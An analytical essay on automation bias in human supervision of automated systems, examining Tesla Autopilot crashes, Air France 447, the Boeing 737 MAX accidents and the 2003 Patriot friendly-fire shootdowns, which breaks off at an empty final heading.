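In 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in eight. Where the data recorded the driver's response, 82% had either not braked or braked less than a second before impact. One of the fatal crashes, in Virginia in July 2023, closely resembled Brown's. The Tesla, travelling at highway speed on a rural road, hit the side of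 a turning tractor-trailer.

NHTSA found that these drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. Fortune (2022) had already reported the agency's finding that many had their hands on the wheel. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not adequately ensure that drivers paid attention.

The crash counts don't establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because there is no comparison group. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla largely receives data only on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes reported to police.

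NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers is better evidence that the design was at fault. In the other Level 2 cars it tested, a driver could adjust the steering and the system would then resume. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. This discouraged drivers from steering alongside the system, so they were more likely to just watch. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver.

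### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had on US roads. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse, and sent owners a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. According to recall wording quoted by Teslarati, the update would also add checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. These checks fell short of the NTSB's 2017 recommendation that the system should not work at all on unsuitable roads.

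In April 2024, on the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened another inquiry, RQ24009, into whether Tesla's software update was an adequate remedy. Quartz reported that NHTSA had learned of crashes involving updated cars and had concerns from its own preliminary tests. Hawkins put the number of these crashes at 20 or more in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*. Twenty crashes among two million cars show that the update did not stop all such accidents, but we can't tell whether it helped without knowing the miles driven before and after it.

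Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so slow distribution of the update can no longer explain such crashes.

NHTSA has since given more attention to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that, despite its name, also needs a driver to supervise it. EA22002 had separately counted 75 crashes involving a test version, one of them fatal. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an inquiry into how well the system detects poor visibility and whether it alerts the driver. This problem is different from inattention, because if the system fails in fog without warning, even a driver who is watching may not realise that he needs to take over. In April, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into a feature for moving parked cars by phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's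 *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Would better-informed drivers have kept watching?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias gets worse as the gap widens between what users think a system can do and what it can do. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and Autopilot's capabilities, and thought the name alone might lead people to trust it too much.

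The software in Brown's car gave him further reason to misjudge the car. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps. The road where he died had junctions and private driveways, but the software classed it as "preferred" and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, said in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual and that the road was arguably a highway.

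The alternative explanation is that people can't keep watching a machine that hardly ever needs them, even when they know its limits. The NTSB, citing research going back to 1993, states that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks requiring "passive vigilance". If a car needed its driver to step in once every 500 hours, someone who commutes for an hour each working day would drive for about two years before watching the road made any difference.

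The two explanations call for different remedies. If drivers mainly lack knowledge of the system, then clearer names, better instructions and perhaps a test should help a lot. If the problem is passive monitoring, informed drivers will also stop paying attention, and carmakers need to keep them involved in the steering, track their eyes, or restrict where the system works.

Brown's crash doesn't settle the matter, because the NTSB concluded only that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it. Each explanation needs a different remedy. The seven messages told him to hold the wheel, but not that the car couldn't detect a truck crossing in front of it. NHTSA's investigation is also weak evidence of what drivers knew, since it relied mostly on video and data logs, which don't show what drivers believed.

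An email from Jon McNeill, Tesla's president at the time, is better evidence for the alternative. Kahn and colleagues quote the email, which he wrote after testing Autopilot in the weeks before Brown's death. He had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and he added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". He presumably understood the system better than almost any customer, so his inattention is hard to explain by ignorance, though this is only one anecdote.

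In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The article cites this as an example of people trusting machines even when warned not to. It doesn't give the number of drivers, describe what they had been told about the car, or compare them with people driving unaided. The result suggests that a warning is not enough for a sizeable minority, but it doesn't show how much better a more specific warning would have worked.

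Passive monitoring seems to explain more of the crash record, particularly crashes where drivers had their hands on the wheel and several seconds to react. Few people can believe a car is safe to leave alone when it keeps telling them to hold the wheel. Still, what drivers believe probably affects when they look away and for how long. A driver who knows his car can't detect crossing traffic has a reason to look up at junctions, even if he can't concentrate for 37 minutes without a break. Kahn and colleagues' proposed standards for user understanding would be most useful if they required such specific knowledge. A general reminder to stay alert would add little to what Tesla's drivers had already been told.

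### From drivers to soldiers

A soldier who supervises an automatic air-defence system has much the same job as a Level 2 driver. Both spend long periods watching a machine that is usually right, and have only seconds to act when it is wrong. Avery, writing about accidents in which a car hands control back to its driver, lists four reasons why people do badly in this position: complacency, inattention, loss of skill and automation bias. Brown got no handover because his car had not detected the problem. A soldier may not get one either if the system mislabels an aircraft and displays the label without indicating any uncertainty.

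Armies should also be wary of measuring supervision as Tesla did, by detecting a hand on the wheel. That is easy to record but shows little about where the driver is looking. Similarly, a record that an officer clicked "approve" on every target shows little about how carefully he checked them. Military systems, like Autopilot, should be restricted to the conditions they were designed for, although a commander at war may find such a restriction harder to obey than a driver, who can steer for himself.

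The Tesla cases differ from military ones in other ways. A driver can see the truck through the windscreen, whereas a soldier may see the aircraft only as a track on a screen, produced by the same system he is supposed to check. In that case, closer attention will not reveal the error unless he has another source of information. The driver also errs by doing nothing, while an officer who must approve each strike errs by acting and can usually prevent the harm by waiting, though waiting is dangerous if a missile is on the way.

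Armies can select operators, limit the length of a watch, assign a second person, and stage false alarms so that operators have to intervene more often than once every two years. Drivers supervise the car alone, with a phone in reach. How often Tesla drivers stop paying attention is therefore a poor guide to how often soldiers will, but the crashes are good evidence that telling someone to supervise a machine does not ensure that they do.

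## Airbus and Boeing cockpits: Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

Airline pilots have training that Tesla drivers lack, and a colleague in the next seat, so Kahn and colleagues use them to illustrate automation bias at the level of design. Their examples are Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. These accidents are strong evidence that cockpit design matters, but most of what went wrong had causes other than pilots trusting automation too much.

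### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. Airbus sets "hard" limits at the edge of this envelope, so the flight computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside it. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, an Airbus A330 with its protections working cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

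Boeing's limits are "soft". The aircraft warns pilots who are about to leave the flight envelope, but they can override the limits. If a mountain appears ahead, a pilot may decide that overstressing the wings is better than hitting it.

A hard limit protects passengers from a pilot's mistake only while the computers have good measurements. A soft limit lets the pilot deal with an emergency that no designer foresaw, but also lets the pilot make it worse. Kahn and colleagues reprint a 2001 summary of both companies' principles, which differ less than this contrast suggests. The 737 MAX would have violated Airbus's principle that automation must not work against the pilot within the normal envelope unless safety absolutely requires it, and Boeing's principle that designers should prefer simplicity first, redundancy second and automation third.

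### The last minutes of Air France 447

The A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Early the next morning it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, among storm clouds. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge, and the less experienced one was flying.

Aircraft measure their speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Air France 447, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and on this flight no display was wrong for more than about 61 seconds.

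At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds disagreed, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The flight computers also rejected the speeds and changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of control rules without stall protection. The co-pilot said "I have the controls" and corrected a roll to the right with large movements of the stick. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

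According to the BEA, level flight needed only small corrections, mostly to the roll. The BEA could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back on his sidestick. Before the emergency began, he had wanted to climb out of the cloud, and he may have been half-consciously carrying out that plan. The blocked probes had also made his display show a false altitude loss of about 300 feet, which he may have been trying to regain.

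His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. The colleague seems to have assumed the correction was under way and went back to diagnosing the fault. On an A330, one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his stick.

The stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it started again and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up further. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three men mentioned the stall warning. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

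### Why the stall warning misled the crew

The stall warning on the A330 depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, which need enough airflow to work. To prevent false alarms, the computers discard the sensors' readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning stops because it has no valid reading.

Flight 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose so high, that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and under this rule the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped, so a pilot who judged his actions by it would have learned to pull up when he needed to push down.

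This logic probably made it much harder for the captain to understand what was happening. It cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the long silence began. The BEA thought that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

Several other reasons more likely explain why the co-pilots did not act during those 54 seconds. The warning was only a sound. The mark on the speed display that would normally have confirmed it had vanished with the speed measurements, and the A330 does not show pilots their angle of attack. Another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. The central screen showed one failure after another, but not the failure of the speed measurements, which had caused the rest.

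The co-pilot may also have thought he was flying too fast. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The aircraft was shaking, which on the A330 happens only near a stall, but pilots' training had also linked such shaking to excessive speed. "I have the impression we have speed," he said, and cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

The feel of the stick did not help him either. In older aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling back to hold the nose up as the speed falls, so he can feel that something is wrong. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust can slow down and stall even if the pilot never moves the stick.

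Kahn and colleagues quote a journalist who asked how pilots could have a computer "yelling" at them that they were stalling and still not realise it. Other crews had reacted in much the same way on earlier flights that the BEA examined, in which A330s and A340s lost their speed readings while cruising. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed.

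These earlier flights provide a comparison group, which accident studies usually lack. The aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, and their crews disbelieved the warning without crashing. Disbelief therefore can't explain this crash by itself; it became fatal here because the crew had already climbed.

### Did the Air France crew trust the machine too much?

The aircraft gave its crew many outputs, some right and some wrong, so the four questions set out earlier must be asked about each output separately.

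| What the aircraft displayed or did | Was it right? | Contrary evidence | Did the pilot flying follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False loss of about 300 feet | No | Little that he could use within seconds | Possibly |
| Stall warning for 54 seconds | Yes | None that was sound | He added thrust but kept the nose up |
| Nose-up cue from the flight director | No | Stall warning and shaking | Probably |
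| Silence of the stall warning | No | Nose high while the aircraft fell fast | Unclear |

The flight director is the best candidate for automation bias, although Kahn and colleagues do not mention it. Its two bars on the main display show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the speeds disagreed and came back automatically when enough of the data seemed valid again. By then the flight director had switched from holding the cruising altitude to guiding the pilot toward a vertical speed, at one point a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot called out the change.

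The BEA thinks the co-pilot probably tried to follow the flight director's bars, because stress and workload led him to trust them "independently of any other parameter". If so, he made a commission error while a correct warning indicated the opposite. The procedure for unreliable speed includes switching the flight director off, but neither co-pilot called for that procedure.

This explanation covers only part of the accident. The nose-up inputs began before the bars returned, and the bars at first indicated that he should lower the nose, so they did not start the climb, though they may have prolonged it. The contrary evidence may also have been hard to use in a cockpit full of alarms. His colleague switched his display to another source to give him a valid speed, but that source was still wrong and the original was about to recover.

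The crew's most serious failure was failing to act on a correct stall warning, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. Over-trust could have caused this in one way. Pilots commonly believed that this kind of aircraft could not stall, and in normal law that was true. The co-pilot may not have grasped what the change to alternate law meant, although his colleague had read it out. If so, he disbelieved the warning because he was relying on a protection that was no longer there. The BEA offers this only as a possibility, and nothing he said confirms it or rules it out.

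### Skills lost and skills never taught

Kahn and colleagues raise a different concern, that automation erodes the skills pilots need when it fails. Flying has become safer partly because pilots now seldom have to take over in difficult conditions, but as a result they get little practice at it. The co-pilot who was flying had flown 368 hours in the previous six months and made 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours in the air.

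"Loss of skill" does not quite describe his case, however, because the BEA found that neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Nobody had shown them how small the margin is in the cruise, when the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the warning.

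An internal Air France report offers some evidence of a wider decline among pilots. It found that some long-haul pilots handled the aircraft poorly, and it noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. It did not measure whether the pilots of Flight 447 had got worse.

The remedy depends on whether pilots are losing a skill or never had it. If they are losing it, an airline can let them fly by hand more often on quiet days. That would not have taught this crew to recover from a stall at 38,000 feet, which pilots cannot practise with passengers aboard. They have to learn it in a simulator, and the BEA warns that simulators teach it badly when trainees know roughly which failure is coming, because they learn the procedure without experiencing the surprise.

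### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. Boeing counteracted this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and the angle of attack seemed too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

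MCAS could push the nose down for about nine seconds at a time. The pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch on the control column, which also moved the stabiliser, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch if the measured angle was still high. It took that measurement from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

Indonesia's accident investigators described in their final report of October 2019 what happened when that sensor was wrong. On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX, and it read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and reached Jakarta. The captain's written report of the trouble was incomplete, and the aircraft went back into service. (Kahn and colleagues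 say that this third incident involved another aircraft, but it was the same one.)

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which is how a 737 warns of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. Other alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the thumb switch more briefly, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

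Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, it sent airlines a bulletin that described repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to treat them as a "runaway stabiliser", a known emergency that pilots handle by switching off the electric power to the stabiliser. The second crew therefore had information that the first crew lacked.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor failed and read about 75 degrees, and the control column began to shake. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew switched off the stabiliser's power, as the bulletin advised. By then the nose was too low, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser manually.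 They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

In their December 2022 report, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash mainly to MCAS. American and French investigators objected that the report covered too little of the crew's actions, including their use of high thrust. The objection was reasonable, since a slower aircraft would have left the crew with more options. But the crew were trying to manage their speed while a false stall warning indicated that they were close to flying too slowly.

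The four questions rule out automation bias as the main explanation for both 737 MAX crashes, whatever else the pilots did badly. MCAS was wrong, the other pilot's instruments contradicted the faulty sensor, and the crews fought the software's commands.

The captain of the Ethiopian flight tried several times to engage the autopilot, although the checklist for unreliable speed begins by switching it off. He may have turned to automation out of habit. But an autopilot normally reduces a pilot's workload, and MCAS did not operate while the autopilot was on, so his attempts are weak evidence of misplaced trust in automation.

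Poor interface design explains more. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and neither crew had it. The aircraft's computers received the evidence that one sensor was faulty, but the pilots saw only the effects of the fault. They had to work out the cause from a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings, much the same problem the Air France crew had faced.

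### What the manufacturers assumed about pilots

Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. Boeing also seems to have neglected redundancy, which its principles placed ahead of automation, since a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. By relying on that sensor, the designers themselves trusted the machine too much.

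Boeing also trusted the pilots too much. It had judged that an unwanted MCAS activation would not be catastrophic, because the crew would quickly recognise and stop it. Kahn and colleagues report that the NTSB found that pilots on all three flights had responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed. According to the NTSB, Boeing's simulator tests had not exposed this mistake because they reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not have to cope with the shaking column and the other alerts. A US House committee later reported that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and found the result catastrophic.

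The BEA had described a similar mistake seven years before. The safety case for the A330 classed a total loss of speed readings as "major", on the assumption that pilots would keep control of the aircraft, diagnose the fault and apply the right procedure. The Air France crew did none of these. Airbus, Air France and the European regulator all knew that the probes could ice up. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace them, but the first Air France aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. In the meantime they regarded the procedure as an adequate safeguard. Crews in the earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply it, but because those flights had ended safely, nobody concluded that the safeguard was inadequate.

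In both cases, engineers had judged a technical failure tolerable because they expected a person to catch it. Kahn and colleagues criticise this reliance on a human in the loop, and that is the best reason for including these crashes in their report. They warn that the "handover" from system to human can become a weak point. The Air France crew received control of the aircraft with no explanation. The MAX crews were in a worse position because the software repeatedly took control back from them.

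The accidents give less support to the claim that design induces automation bias, because a flurry of alerts can confuse pilots without making them trust the automation too much. The flight director would have been a better example for Kahn and colleagues. Its bars disappeared when the data were bad, so they seemed trustworthy when they returned. The BEA questioned whether they should return automatically.

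The changes to the 737 MAX also suggest that over-trust by pilots was not the problem. Before US regulators let the plane fly again in November 2020, Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and never to push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter by pulling back. The regulators also made simulator training compulsory. Most of these changes leave a pilot with less to correct, and none would make him more sceptical of his instruments.

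### The courts

Boeing may have done worse than over-trust its pilots. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about MCAS. Boeing had withheld information that officials needed when they decided how much training pilots should have, so too much trust alone does not explain their decision. In November 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the criminal case at the government's request, after Boeing had agreed to spend more than $1.1 billion on fines, compensation and safety improvements. His decision did not settle how much each party had contributed to the crashes.

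French courts have examined the causes of the Air France 447 crash more closely, and have disagreed. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for that acquittal. On 26 November 2025 they requested convictions instead, according to Bir (2026), *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*.

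On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France and declared them "solely and entirely responsible". According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots and to inform them adequately. The court did not rule out that the pilots had made errors, but the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against them". She criticised the lower court for overlooking the chain of causes that had led to their actions.

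Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Both have said they will appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), so the ruling may be overturned.

The judgment conflicts less with the BEA's findings than it first appears to. The BEA lists the co-pilot's inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, but its task is to improve safety, not to assign blame. A pilot's mistake can cause a crash without being his fault if nobody prepared him for the situation. The word "solely" is harder to defend as an account of what happened. Crews on earlier flights had also lost their speed readings and ignored the stall warning, without climbing into a stall. Better training might well have saved Flight 447, but something about that night or those two pilots also made a difference.

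## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

The US Army crews who operated the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq believed their automation, whereas the pilots in the airliner crashes mostly disbelieved theirs or fought against it. During the invasion of 2003, Patriot twice reported an incoming missile where there was none, and its own missiles then destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Of the cases in the CSET report, these look most like automation bias. The Army relied on Patriot more than it should have, but it is less clear that the crews did, because little of the evidence against the system reached them.

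### How Patriot labels a track and fires

A typical Patriot battery includes a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2003, two soldiers in a van controlled the firing. The Army first designed the system to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded it to intercept tactical ballistic missiles, short-range rockets such as the Iraqi Scud.

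Every track the radar picks up needs a label, such as friend, unknown or hostile. The label is based on the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on its response to IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The right code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either.

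Either a person or the computer can assign the label, and either can decide to fire. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot's options with those of the Navy's Aegis.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person labels each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer labels tracks | Automatic identification mode | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines |
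| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto-SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

(On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. The drop-track doctrine removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather.)

In the semi-automatic engagement mode, the missile stays on its launcher unless the operator acts, so the operator is a human in the loop. In the automatic mode, the system fires without operator action, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

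Patriot and Aegis are a little less alike than they look in the table. An Aegis crew can switch on each of the three identification doctrines separately. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points where an operator can influence it. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 shootdowns.

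Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the Army built in the 1970s to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace, where tracks are easier to mislabel. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they do not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

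In the 2003 war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, hitting eight and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

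### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

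The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system had classified the descending Tornado as a missile because it met very broad criteria, which programmers had based on the anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

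The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked it before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The battery also could not fall back on Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because its crew had not loaded the codes.

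The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that the computer decided to fire.

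The crew approved the launch, which the rules of engagement allowed as self-defence. Patriot was probably in semi-automatic mode, because Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed the engagement in that mode in some of the incidents. They can hardly mean the F/A-18 incident, since the batteries involved in it were in automatic mode.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds, but he mentions the incident only in passing, as an example of how fast crews must decide about ballistic missiles. Patriot had not labelled the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The board also had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably more accurate. The difference matters because a crew can make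 a radio call in a minute but not in ten seconds.

The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is heading for their radar have a strong reason not to wait.

### The F-16 and the Navy F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board explains that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery had been preparing to fire, in which case the pilot may have prevented another shootdown. It is unclear how the system had labelled the F-16,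 so the incident is little help in judging whether Patriot crews trusted their machine too much.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby rather than leave automatic mode, so Patriot could still select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready again.

Pilots were worried as well. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala.

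In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot labelled a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile was a PAC-3, a new type that finds its target with its own seeker as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

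Nobody approved this shot in the ordinary sense. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the rush. Under the new safeguard, the same order could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on the mode, so the safeguard worked only if whoever gave the order remembered the mode.

The military officially placed more of the blame on the operators. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the investigation traced the shootdown to people at two Patriot batteries and a command post. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found the batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated standard procedures, but the published summary did not elaborate. Hawley also wrote in 2007 that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18. His later account, which describes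 a false track, is more specific, and he had read documents from the official inquiries, but he published it almost 14 years after the event.

Which version is right affects how easily the crew could have discovered the mistake. If the track was White's aircraft, an IFF query or a call to another unit might have exposed the error. If it was a false track, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query, and an operator would also expect no reply from a real missile. A second battery reporting the same track would have been weak evidence that the track was real if the interference affected both radars.

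An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, when it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. According to Ricks, a spokeswoman for US Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, did not hold the soldiers responsible.

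### Doctrine, drill and the memory of 1991

Hawley's diagnosis of the Patriot operators is automation bias, but he traces it to decisions that the Army had made years earlier.

During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode to intercept Scuds because semi-automatic mode was too slow. The Army claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army later reduced its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, and government auditors put the figure at 9%. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as proof of a hit, so the true rate is uncertain. The Army nonetheless left the war "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it, and came to rely on the automatic mode.

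Even a perfect record against Scuds would show only that Patriot can hit what it fires at, which has little bearing on whether it can tell a Scud from a Tornado. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of close calls with friendly aircraft, which people blamed on mislabelled tracks in automatic mode. Later tests also showed that Patriot sometimes mislabelled tracks, but the Army did not account for this in its training or procedures.

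According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army manual from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, reversing the guidance from 1984. If an operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, a real missile gets through in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode Patriot fires at whatever it has labelled as a threat. The risk of firing at a mislabelled aircraft may be worth taking under a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to approve each shot, but it is harder to justify when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

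After 1991 the Army also reduced its Patriot crews' training and experience, which left them less able to question the computer. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Operators could pass by carrying out the routine correctly, so they might never have practised deciding that the computer was wrong. The inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

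Hawley had offered this explanation before the shootdowns, which counts in its favour. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about automated air defence, and a member of the team that investigated the shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything that happened. His warning partly answers the complaint that "complacency" is only a label people attach to accidents afterwards. The prediction was loose, though. Hawley admits that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but not when or how many.

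### What could the crews have known?

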